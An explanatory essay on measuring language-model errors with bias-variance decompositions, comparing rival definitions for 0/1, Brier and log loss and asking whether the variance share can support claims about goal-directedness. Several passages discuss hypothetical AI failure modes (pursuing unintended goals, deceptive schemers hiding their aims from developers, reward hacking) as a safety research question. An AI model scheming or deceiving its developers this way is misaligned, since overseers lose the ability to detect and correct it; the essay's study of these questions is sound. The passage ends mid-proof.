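# Can bias-variance decompositions of language model errors support claims about goal-directedness?

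## Bias, variance and the claim about goals

A bias-variance decomposition splits the average error of a predictor whose output involves chance into two parts. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictor's outputs. Variance is the scatter of the individual outputs around that average. Statisticians have used this decomposition for decades to study how learning methods go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied it to large language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

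They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and their question was about safety. A very capable AI system might fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, such as turning everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might fail erratically. Their example of erratic failure is a system that sets out to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. To address this question, they have to use a statistic about repeated answers to support a claim about goal-directedness, which is roughly the degree to which pursuing some outcome explains what a system does. The arithmetic for squared error is short and uncontroversial, but there is dispute about what else is needed to reach a conclusion about goals.

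### Why one question gets many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that a higher temperature flattens the distribution, so less likely tokens appear more often. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0, repeated requests for the same program may return code that differs only in a variable name or code that uses an entirely different algorithm. Each answer or run that a model produces this way is called a sample.

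Every token affects the ones after it, so small early differences can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (language models that work in a loop with software tools) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that automated tests mark as solved or unsolved. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. Results varied even at temperature 0, where one agent's score over the whole set ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%.

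Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces that leftover variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests the server processes together. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher.

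Many questions produce almost no spread in a model's answers. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and a language model rate sentences containing words like "only" and "even". The model's ratings stayed highly stable over 20 samples per item at every temperature from 0 to 2. Temperature only rescales the probabilities a model already assigns, and here the model put nearly all the probability on one response per item.

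Scoring a sample also requires a target and a loss. The target is the answer or outcome that counts as correct, such as the right letter on a multiple-choice test or a program that passes its tests. The loss is a rule that turns the gap between the sample and the target into a number. The model's error on that question is its average loss over many samples.

A model's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks every time or different tasks on different runs. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt in one of its two set-ups. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5% of them every time and 52.9% at least once. So it failed about 47% of the tasks in all five attempts, and on another 37% or so it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The bias-variance decomposition is meant to measure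 each of these kinds of unreliability.

### The squared-error identity

The split between bias and variance is easiest to see with numerical answers and squared error, the squared distance between answer and target. Suppose the target is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, and so does a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The first model's error is all bias because it misses by the same amount in the same direction every time, while the second's is all variance because its answers average 10, even though each one is wrong.

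To separate the two patterns in general, let $y$ be the target, $X$ a sample, and $m = \mathbb{E}[X]$ the mean over all the samples the model might produce. This mean is the central prediction, the one value that stands in for the whole collection. The gap between a sample and the target breaks up into a gap from sample to mean and a gap from mean to target:

$$X - y = (X - m) + (m - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

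$$(X-y)^2 = (X-m)^2 + 2(X-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2.$$

Now average over samples. The quantity $m - y$ is a constant, and the deviations $X - m$ average to zero because $m$ is the mean, so the middle term vanishes. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(m-y)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(X-m)^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Many writers call the middle quantity "bias squared". Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, object that the square comes only from using squared loss and does not appear with other losses. They therefore use "bias" for the loss of the central prediction against the target, which is more convenient when other losses are considered.

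If the target is 10 and a model answers 11, 13 or 15 with equal probability, the central prediction is 13. The bias is $(13-10)^2 = 9$, and the variance is $(4+0+4)/3 \approx 2.67$. They add up to the error, 11.67, which is the average of the squared distances from the target (1, 9 and 25).

Computing the bias of a model's answers requires knowing the right answer, while computing their variance does not. The two also respond to different remedies. Averaging the numbers from four independent samples would cut the variance in this example to 0.67 but leave the bias at 9, because all samples from the same model share the same systematic error.

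### From retraining to resampling

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ in the identity means "average over whatever is random". The identity holds for any source of randomness, but the meaning of the bias and variance terms depends on which source one picks.

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) treats the training data as the source of randomness. It averages over all the data sets of a given size that might have been drawn from the same source. Its variance therefore measures how much $f(x; D)$, the prediction that a learning method makes on input $x$ after training on a data set $D$, would change if one trained again on different examples. The "dilemma" is that reducing either bias or variance tends to increase the other. For instance, a nearest-neighbour method predicts by averaging the responses of the $k$ training examples closest to the new input.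 With $k = 1$, the prediction depends on a single example and varies a lot from one data set to the next, so variance is high. When $k$ equals the size of the data set, the prediction is the same overall average for every input, which is very stable but badly biased for most problems.

Wood and colleagues explain the classical picture with a dartboard. The bullseye is the target for one test input, and each dart is the prediction of a model trained on a different training set. They add that the randomness can come from any chance element in learning, such as a neural network's random starting weights. If the data are noisy, so that the same input can have different correct responses, the decomposition includes a third term for that noise. This term is zero when each question has one fixed right answer.

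In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues apply the bias-variance decomposition to repeated runs of one trained model on the same task, with its weights fixed. Each run gives one sample. The samples vary because of what the abstract calls "test-time randomness", the chance involved in using a model rather than training it.

Resampling was barely an option for older systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that earlier probabilistic models such as classifiers can typically output their best prediction directly, so running them twice on the same input reveals little. People are no easier to resample because they cannot fully forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a language model starts afresh on every run.

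Resampling one model's outputs holds constant every accident of training that its weights preserve, so some errors move from variance to bias. Suppose a training set contains a misprinted date for a treaty, and the model learns the misprint. Training on most other collections of documents would have produced the correct date, so the classical decomposition counts this mistake mostly as variance. But the model that learned the misprint may repeat it in every run, in which case the resampling decomposition counts the mistake entirely as bias.

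The spread between runs depends on sampling settings, such as temperature, that training does not set. These settings can also shift the average result. In Bjarnason and colleagues' other set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, a gap far larger than the variation between whole runs. So the bias and variance of a language model are properties of the model together with its sampling settings.

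### The variance share

Hägele and colleagues are less interested in how large the two parts are than in their proportions. For question $i$, write $B_i$ for the bias and $V_i$ for the variance. The variance share is variance divided by total error, with both summed over the set of questions:

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sum_i (B_i + V_i)}.$$

For the single question with answers 11, 13 and 15, the share is $2.67/11.67 \approx 0.23$, so a little under a quarter of the error comes from scatter. A share of 0 means that all samples on each question yield the same outcome and some of those outcomes are wrong. A share of 1 means that the central prediction is right on every question and all the error comes from scatter around it. If a model makes no errors, the share is undefined.

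Questions with large errors count for more because the sums are taken before the division. For example, a second question might also have target 10, with the model answering 9, 10 or 11 with equal probability. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 0.67, so its own share is 1. The share for both questions together is $3.33/12.33 \approx 0.27$, whereas the average of the two separate shares is 0.61.

The share also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Answers of 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5 to the first question would be far more accurate but have exactly the same share, 0.23. Hägele and colleagues intend this, because they want to compare the kind of error across models that differ in their amount of error.

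They call the quantity "error incoherence", a name that is itself disputed. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, also describe the measure as a split of task error into a systematic part and a noisy part, but deny that variation in answers is by itself a sign of incoherence. One of the original paper's authors, replying to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. "Variance share" is the plainest label, and it leaves open what the number implies about goals.

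### From the variance share to goals

Hägele and colleagues' measurements build on an idea in a 2023 essay by the senior author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained the system to have. If so, they add, research on reward hacking (earning a high score by means the designers did not intend) and on badly chosen training goals becomes relatively more important.

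To get from a variance share to that conclusion, one needs at least five premises.

1. The variance share describes how a model's failures spread over repeated runs. For numbers and squared error this is close to true by definition. Multiple-choice letters and pieces of software have no obvious mean, however, so somebody has to decide what the central prediction is and which loss to use.

2. A wrong goal would produce the same failure from run to run. Critics complained that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their real aims from their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about one particular outcome that its developers do not want.

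3. Failures that differ from run to run serve no goal. This goes further than premise 2, which would only rule out a fixed wrong goal behind the varying failures. Asked about a model with a tiny bias and a variance a thousand times larger, Sohl-Dickstein replied that any goal it pursued without having been trained to do so would "not be self consistent across instances, or across time". The reply made an exception for harmful goals that developers train into a model directly.

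4. Failures on tests with known answers resemble the failures that matter for safety. Without a target there is no bias to compute, so the measurements come from tasks such as exam questions, code that must pass tests and mathematical functions with a known minimum. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

5. The measured trends carry over to more capable models on longer tasks. Here Sohl-Dickstein appeals to scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's loss falls as developers increase its size and training data. Such curves have often held from toy systems all the way up to the large models of today, and Sohl-Dickstein expects similar curves for bias and variance to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

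## Rival definitions for right-or-wrong answers

A model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and letters can't be averaged. The grader assigns a loss of 0 if the letter is right and 1 if it is wrong. Under this 0/1 loss, a model's error on a question is the share of its samples that are wrong. Since the mid-1990s, statisticians have tried to divide such error rates into bias and variance, mainly to study how classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) depend on their training data. Zor and Windeatt (2021) review the drawbacks of the main proposals in *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* and find that none is universally accepted.

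We can compare the proposals using two invented questions with four options each. The right answer to both is A. On question 1, a model answers A in 60% of its samples, B in 30% and C in 10%. On question 2, it answers A in 30%, B in 60% and C in 10%. The error rates are therefore 0.4 and 0.7. The original definitions average over training sets, and most allow for noise in the target. Here we average over one model's samples, and the target has no noise.

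### Where the squared-error identity breaks

The squared-error identity relies on deviations from the mean averaging to zero. Answer letters have no mean, so 0/1 loss needs a different central prediction. The mean is the fixed value with the smallest average squared distance to the samples. Likewise, the mode, or most common answer, is the fixed answer with the smallest average 0/1 loss against the samples.

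Write $p_k$ for the share of samples that give answer $k$, $y$ for the right answer and $m$ for the mode. The obvious definitions are then

$$\text{bias} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m = y \\ 1 & \text{if } m \neq y \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = P(X \neq m) = 1 - p_m.$$

On question 1 the mode is right, so the bias is 0. The variance is 0.4, and the two add up to the error rate. On question 2 the mode is B, which is wrong, so the bias is 1. The variance is again 0.4, and the sum is 1.4, which is twice the true error rate and higher than any error rate can be.

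The surplus comes from samples that differ from a wrong mode. Each of them adds 1 to the sum because the mode is wrong and another 1 because the sample differs from the mode. The samples with answer A are right and have a loss of 0, so the sum overcounts their loss by 2. The samples with answer C have a loss of 1, so the sum overcounts their loss by 1. The average excess is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.7$, which is the gap between 1.4 and 0.7.

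### How scatter can lower the error

If the model always gave its most common answer, it would get question 1 right every time and question 2 wrong every time. Scatter therefore raises its error from 0 to 0.4 on question 1 and lowers it from 1 to 0.7 on question 2. Scatter can help on question 2 because a wrong answer already has the largest possible 0/1 loss, so a different answer can't do worse and may be right. Under squared error, variance always adds to the error, wherever the mean lies.

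Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, worked this out for classifiers that choose between two options by estimating their probabilities. Such a classifier picks whichever option it rates above one half. Suppose its estimate for the right option varies from one training set to the next, roughly along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier errs whenever the estimate falls below one half, so

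$$\text{error rate} = \tilde{\Phi}\!\left(\frac{\mu - 1/2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\Phi}(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With $\mu = 0.6$, halving $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the error rate from 0.31 to 0.16. With $\mu = 0.4$, the same reduction in spread raises it from 0.69 to 0.84.

The mean estimate matters mostly for which side of one half it lies on. Friedman calls its distance on the wrong side the "boundary bias" and describes the interaction with variance as multiplicative. A mean estimate of 0.6 for an option that is certainly right is badly biased as a probability, but the classifier almost never errs if the estimates vary little. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, called the result counterintuitive and derived a correction to the squared-error formula that helps explain it. Friedman's analysis does not split error into a sum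 of bias and variance. It also requires probability estimates and exactly two options, so it assigns no values to the two example questions.

### Three definitions that add up

Other statisticians insisted that bias and variance sum to the error rate, and each of their definitions pays for this in a different way.

Kong and Dietterich (1995), in *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*, made the earliest proposal. They explain the idea in a companion report, Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. If a learning method gets a case wrong more than half the time, they count the case as a systematic error. The bias is then 1, and otherwise it is 0. The variance is whatever remains:

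$$\text{variance} = \text{error rate} - \text{bias}.$$

This gives a variance of 0.4 on question 1 and $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$ on question 2. The negative value means that scatter in the answers reduces the error on question 2 by 0.3, so this variance can't be a measure of how widely answers scatter.

In one experiment, they trained a decision-tree program 200 times on a problem where a sloping line separates two categories. On average, a tree misclassified 536 of 22,801 test points, and they attributed 297 of these errors to bias and 239 to variance. The 239 is the average number of errors a tree made at points that most trees got right, minus the average number it avoided at points that most trees got wrong.

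The threshold of one half causes a further problem when there are more than two options. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers A in 40% of samples, B in 30% and C in 30%. A vote among many samples would choose A, but the error rate is 0.6, so Kong and Dietterich's rule assigns a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.4.

Negative variance was one of the shortcomings that Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, set out to avoid. They compare the whole set of answer frequencies with the target. Let $t_k$ be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Then

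$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (t_k - p_k)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

Expanding the first square gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2$, which cancels with the same term in the variance and leaves $1 - p_y$, the error rate. On question 1, the bias is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.13$ and the variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.46) = 0.27$. On question 2, the bias is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01) = 0.43$, while the variance stays at 0.27 because the frequencies are the same numbers in a different order.

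These terms are never negative and always sum to the error rate, but the bias no longer describes the error of the most common answer. On question 1, the bias is 0.13 even though the model's most common answer is right. The formulas are a decomposition of squared error. When each sample is a single letter, they equal half the bias and variance terms of the Brier score, a squared-distance loss for probabilities.

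Another common objection is that Kohavi and Wolpert's formula assigns bias to even the best possible classifier when targets are noisy. If the correct label for an input is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, the best classifier always predicts A, but the formula counts the difference between 100% and 70% as bias. This objection doesn't apply to exam questions with one right answer, because the best classifier then matches the target exactly.

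Kohavi and Wolpert also warn that plugging observed frequencies into the formulas gives biased estimates, because a finite set of samples tends to be less spread out than the distribution behind it. With 30 samples of question 1, the estimated variance would average 0.261 instead of 0.27, and the estimated bias would average 0.139 instead of 0.13. These errors are small and can be corrected, but the corrected bias can be negative.

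Leo Breiman's solution is to give the entire error on a question to one term. If the mode is right, all the error is variance, and if the mode is wrong, all of it is bias:

$$(\text{bias}, \text{variance}) = \begin{cases} (0,\; 1 - p_y) & \text{if } m = y \\ (1 - p_y,\; 0) & \text{if } m \neq y. \end{cases}$$

So question 1 has a variance of 0.4 and no bias, and question 2 has a bias of 0.7 and no variance, even though 40% of the samples on each question differ from the mode. *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998), the published version of a 1996 report, defines the terms this way because Breiman was studying methods that train many classifiers and let them vote, and wanted "variance" to mean the part of the error that voting removes.

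Voting would eliminate all the error on question 1, but on question 2 it would raise the error from 0.7 to 1, because B would win every vote. Breiman likewise found, on four artificial problems, that voting among decision trees trained on independent data removed all the variance, which had been between 14 and 21 percentage points, but increased the bias every time, in one case from 1.5 to 3.4 points. Breiman granted that "bias" and "variance" are "somewhat misleading" terms for classification, because they lack properties that they commonly have when the predictions are numbers.

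### Domingos's multiplier

The version that Hägele and colleagues cite for 0/1 loss came in 2000 from Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Domingos keeps the obvious definitions, with the mode as central prediction, and puts a multiplier $c$ in front of the variance:

$$\text{error rate} = \text{bias} + c \times \text{variance}, \qquad c = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } m = y \\ -P(X = y \mid X \neq m) & \text{if } m \neq y. \end{cases}$$

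When the mode is wrong, $c$ is minus the probability that a sample is right, given that it differs from the mode. On question 2, 40% of samples differ from B and 30% of all samples are right, so $c = -0.3/0.4 = -0.75$. The formula then gives $1 - 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, the correct error rate. This works because every right answer differs from the wrong mode, so multiplying the share of samples that differ by the fraction of them that are right gives the total share of right answers, which the formula subtracts from the bias of 1.

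With only two options, any sample that differs from the wrong one must be right, so the multiplier is exactly −1. Domingos proves this for two-class problems and proves a separate theorem, which uses the conditional probability, for problems with more classes. Hägele and colleagues give the multiplier as either 1 or −1 for any number of options. For question 2, their formula gives an error rate of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ instead of 0.7. Domingos also shows that, without noise, the error rate is at least the difference between bias and variance and at most their sum. Here 0.6 is the lower limit, which a model would reach only if all its samples other than B were A.

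Their multiple-choice questions have four options, so the correct formula is the one for many classes. The mistake doesn't affect their measurements, because they report bias and variance for 0/1 loss separately and neither involves the multiplier. Their main multiple-choice results also use a different loss.

The multiplier $c$ also depends on the number of options. If the samples that differ from a wrong mode spread evenly over the remaining options, $c$ is −1 with two options, −1/2 with three and −1/3 with four. Domingos concludes that, other things being equal, 0/1 loss becomes less tolerant of variance as the number of classes grows.

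Domingos tested the decomposition on 30 standard data sets, using decision trees among other methods. When he varied the depth of the trees, variance typically removed enough error on cases where the most common prediction was wrong to offset a large part of the error it added elsewhere. This may help explain why decision trees classify well even though small changes in the training data can alter them drastically. It also means that high 0/1 variance can lower accuracy only slightly overall.

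### James: why two terms are not enough

Under squared error, variance measures both how much the predictions scatter and how much error that scatter causes. Bias has a similar double role. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, argues that much of the disagreement over definitions comes from trying to make one bias term and one variance term fill both roles under losses that don't allow it.

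James starts from three requirements. Any general definition should reduce to the usual bias and variance under squared error. Variance should depend only on the predictions, never be negative, and be zero only if the predictions never change. Bias should depend only on the central prediction and the central value of the target, and should be zero when they agree. These requirements are incompatible with another natural one, that bias and variance sum to the error.

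The model's answers to question 2 show the conflict. It answers A in 30% of samples, B in 60% and C in 10%. If B were the right answer, the mode would be right and the bias would have to be 0, so the variance would have to equal the error rate, 0.4. The variance must not depend on the target, so it is still 0.4 when the right answer is A. The error rate is then 0.7, so the bias must be 0.3.

Suppose another model answers B in 90% of samples and A in 10%. By the same reasoning, its variance is 0.1. When the right answer is A, its error rate is 0.9, so its bias must be 0.8. But the bias may depend only on the mode and the target, which are B and A for both models, so the same bias would have to equal both 0.3 and 0.8.

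James therefore uses two pairs of terms. Variance and bias keep their ordinary meanings, with the same definitions as in Domingos. The "variance effect" is the change in error that results from the scatter, and the "systematic effect" is the change that results from the central prediction missing the target. For a question with one right answer, and with $L$ for the loss,

$$\text{variance effect} = \mathbb{E}[L(X, y)] - L(m, y), \qquad \text{systematic effect} = L(m, y).$$

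These two effects always add up to the error rate because $L(m, y)$ cancels. The variance is 0.4 on both questions, but its effect is 0.4 on question 1 and −0.3 on question 2. Under squared error, the variance equals its effect and the bias equals the systematic effect, so they don't need separate names.

Robert Tibshirani had taken nearly the same approach in a 1996 technical report. As James describes it, Tibshirani's variance is also the chance that a prediction differs from the mode, and his "aggregation effect" equals the variance effect. Tibshirani splits the error into bias and aggregation effect, without including the variance as a term. James extends the approach from classification to any symmetric loss, meaning a loss that stays the same when the prediction and target are swapped.

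On this view, much of the older dispute is about what "variance" should mean. On the two example questions, Kong and Dietterich's variance is the same as James's variance effect, and an effect can reasonably be negative.

The separation also means that the same amount of scatter can have different effects on the error rate. James gives an example with three classes and a noisy target. Two classifiers have the same mode and the same variance of 0.5, and differ only in their other answers. The first gives the most likely label in 40% of cases, and its scatter lowers the error rate by 0.01. The second gives that label in only 10% of cases, and its scatter raises the error rate by 0.11. Scatter can raise the error rate here because the target is noisy, so the mode is sometimes correct even though it isn't the most likely label. When a question has a single right answer, scatter around a wrong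 mode cannot raise the error rate.

### The definitions on the same answers

Friedman's analysis is missing from this comparison because it needs probability estimates for two options. The last column states what each definition sacrifices.

| Definition | Question 1: bias, variance | Question 2: bias, variance | Sum that gives the error rates (0.4 and 0.7) | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
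| Kong and Dietterich | 0, 0.4 | 1, −0.3 | bias + variance | Non-negative variance |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.13, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.27 | bias + variance | Bias as the error of the most common answer |
| Breiman | 0, 0.4 | 0.7, 0 | bias + variance | Variance as a measure of scatter |
| Tibshirani | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | bias + aggregation effect (0 + 0.4; 1 − 0.3) | Additivity of bias and variance |
| Domingos | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | bias + multiplier × variance (0 + 1 × 0.4; 1 − 0.75 × 0.4) | Additivity of bias and variance |
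| James | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | systematic effect + variance effect (0 + 0.4; 1 − 0.3) | Additivity of bias and variance |

All the definitions except Kohavi and Wolpert's agree on question 1. The definitions differ mainly on question 2, where the model usually gives the same wrong answer but sometimes gives the right one.

Results from definitions with a cut-off can also change abruptly. If a model's rate of right answers on a two-option question rises from 49% to 51%, Breiman's decomposition of its failures switches from all bias (0.51) to all variance (0.49). Under the definitions of Domingos and James, bias drops from 1 to 0. Kohavi and Wolpert's bias only moves from 0.26 to 0.24, and their variance stays at 0.25. With a few dozen samples, chance would often determine whether the measured rate for such a question was above or below 50%, so calling the model's failures on it "systematic" would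 mean little.

Differences this large also appear outside invented examples. James simulated a task with 26 overlapping categories and trained several kinds of classifier on many independent data sets. One, a decision tree, had an error rate of 33.5%, of which 23.1 points were unavoidable because the categories overlap. The tree's variance was 1.3 points by Kong and Dietterich's definition, 8.8 by Breiman's, 16.8 by Kohavi and Wolpert's and 25.1 by James's own. Part of the spread comes from this noise, because Kong and Dietterich's definition has no noise term and counts most of the noise as bias. But even with noise set aside, James's variance of 25.1 and variance effect of 8.2 measure different things about the tree.

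In the same simulation, variance and variance effect had a correlation of 99% across the seven classifiers, and the median correlation across six data sets in the paper was 81%. Variance was thus a good guide to how much error it added, and its average effect was never negative in the simulations. However, these classifiers rarely had a wrong mode. In the 26-category task, the mode differed from the best possible answer on at most 8.5% of inputs. A language model's most common answer may often be wrong on hard exam questions, and there variance could rise while the net error it adds falls.

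### Adding up over a set of questions

The variance share is total variance divided by total error, so it makes sense only if variance is part of the error, which Domingos's variance is not. Over the two example questions, the biases add up to 1, the variances to 0.8 and the error rates to 1.1, so the bias and variance "shares" would add up to about 164%.

Applying the multiplier first restores the sum but allows positive and negative amounts to cancel. Domingos calls the resulting quantity the net variance, and over the two questions it is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. A test with three questions like the first and four like the second would have a net variance of $3 \times 0.4 - 4 \times 0.3 = 0$. The share would then be 0, which is supposed to indicate perfectly repeatable failure, even though 40% of the samples on every question differ from the most common answer.

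Hägele and colleagues point out that the multiplier depends on whether the mode is right, so averaging the two terms separately over a set of questions does not recover the average error. They therefore report bias and variance but no share for 0/1 loss, and compute their shares from losses that compare whole sets of probabilities. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms or Breiman's would allow a share for 0/1 loss, because the terms in each pair are non-negative and add up to the error, but its value would depend on the pair chosen. On question 2, for example, Breiman's variance is zero and Kohavi and Wolpert's is 0.27.

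## Definitions for probability forecasts, and which losses split cleanly

A model can give a probability for each option instead of choosing one letter. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models in their tests to end their exam answers this way. These forecasts are lists of numbers, so we can average them, which avoids most of the problems with 0/1 loss.

The Brier score and log loss are common losses for forecasts. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the target vector, which has 1 for the right option and 0 elsewhere. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the right option. Both split exactly into bias and variance, but around different central predictions, so the same samples can have a different variance share under each loss.

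On a two-option question, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.9 in half of its samples and 0.5 in the other half.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no new theory. Write $X_k$ for the probability that a sample gives to option $k$, $t_k$ for the target and $m_k = \mathbb{E}[X_k]$ for the arithmetic mean. The squared-error identity holds for each option separately, and adding it up over the options gives

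$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (X_k - t_k)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k (m_k - t_k)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k (X_k - m_k)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

In the example, the mean forecast is 0.7 for the right option and 0.3 for the other. The bias is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. Every sample differs from the mean by 0.2 on both options, so the variance is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The variance share is $0.08/0.26 \approx 0.31$.

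The arithmetic mean does not work for log loss. The average log loss of the samples is 0.399 and the log loss of the mean forecast of 0.7 is 0.357, which leaves 0.043 for the scatter. If the other option had been right, the average log loss would be 1.498 and the log loss of the mean forecast would be 1.204, which leaves 0.294. The samples scatter equally in both cases, so a variance that measures only scatter can't have both values.

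The geometric mean solves this problem. For each option, average the logarithms of the probabilities and undo the logarithm:

$$G_k = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln X_k]\big).$$

These numbers usually add up to less than 1. Call their sum $Z$, and divide by it to get a proper forecast, $c_k = G_k / Z$. If $y$ is the right option, the average log loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln X_y] = -\ln G_y = -\ln (Z c_y) = \underbrace{-\ln c_y}_{\text{bias}} \; \underbrace{-\ln Z}_{\text{variance}}.$$

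The first term is the log loss of the central prediction $c$. The second term doesn't depend on which option is right. A geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so $Z$ is at most 1 and the second term is never negative.

It remains to show that $-\ln Z$ is an average loss of the samples against the central prediction. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

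measures how poorly a forecast $q$ fits events that really have probabilities $p$. If one option is certain, it reduces to log loss. The average divergence between the central prediction and the samples is

$$\mathbb{E}[D(c \,\|\, X)] = \sum_k c_k \big(\ln c_k - \mathbb{E}[\ln X_k]\big) = \sum_k c_k \ln \frac{c_k}{G_k} = -\ln Z,$$

since $c_k/G_k = 1/Z$ for every option and the $c_k$ sum to 1.

In the example, the geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.671$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.224$. They add up to 0.894, and dividing by this sum gives a central prediction of 0.75 for the right option. The bias is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.288$, the variance is $-\ln 0.894 \approx 0.112$, and the share is 0.28.

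The shares of 0.31 and 0.28 are close, but that is a feature of these numbers. If the more confident forecast is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the two losses give very different answers:

| Forecasts for the right option | Loss | Central prediction | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | Brier | 0.70 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | Log loss | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.28 |
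| 0.99 and 0.5 | Brier | 0.745 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | Log loss | 0.91 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.73 |

Raising the right option's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small change in distance, which the Brier score measures. But it also cuts the wrong option's probability by a factor of ten, and log loss depends on such ratios. If a sample gives an option a probability of 0, the logarithm is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues first add a tiny constant to every probability. Their main multiple-choice results use log loss, and they found qualitatively similar results with the Brier score.

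The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters too. If we score a sample by $D(X \,\|\, t)$ instead of $D(t \,\|\, X)$, the central prediction is the forecast $z$ with the smallest average $D(X \,\|\, z)$. The only part of this average that depends on $z$ is $-\sum_k \mathbb{E}[X_k] \ln z_k$, which is smallest when $z$ is the arithmetic mean, so the centre moves from 0.75 back to 0.70. However, the reversed divergence is useless for exam questions. It becomes infinite if a forecast gives any probability to something that can't happen, as Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*.

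### Bregman divergences

Tom Heskes published the decomposition for KL divergence in 1998. It turned out to be a special case of a more general result about Bregman divergences, a family of losses that also includes squared error.

To build a Bregman divergence, start with a function $F$ whose graph curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. Draw the tangent at the prediction $x$. The tangent touches the graph at $x$ and lies below it everywhere else. The divergence is the height of the graph above this tangent, measured at the target $s$:

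$$D_F(s \,\|\, x) = F(s) - F(x) - F'(x)\,(s - x).$$

With $F(x) = x^2$, a target of 10 and a prediction of 13, the Bregman divergence is $100 - 169 - 26 \times (-3) = 9$, which is the squared error. For forecasts with several options, the slope $F'$ becomes a list of slopes, one per option. The function $\sum_k p_k^2$ gives the Brier score, and $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ gives the KL divergence. A Bregman divergence is never negative and is zero only when prediction and target are equal, but swapping the two usually changes its value.

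The family covers every strictly proper loss. A loss is strictly proper if a forecaster minimises its expected value only by reporting the true probabilities. Alamri and colleagues explain that the expected value of any such loss is a Bregman divergence plus an entropy term that depends only on the true probabilities. If one answer is certainly right, the entropy term is zero for both the Brier score and log loss.

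Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that all these divergences split. Pfau first posted it on a personal website in 2013, and the later version stresses that the result was already known and credits earlier work. The proof can be arranged to look much like the one for squared error. Let $c$ be any fixed prediction. Subtracting two divergences from the same sample $X$ removes the terms that involve $X$ alone:

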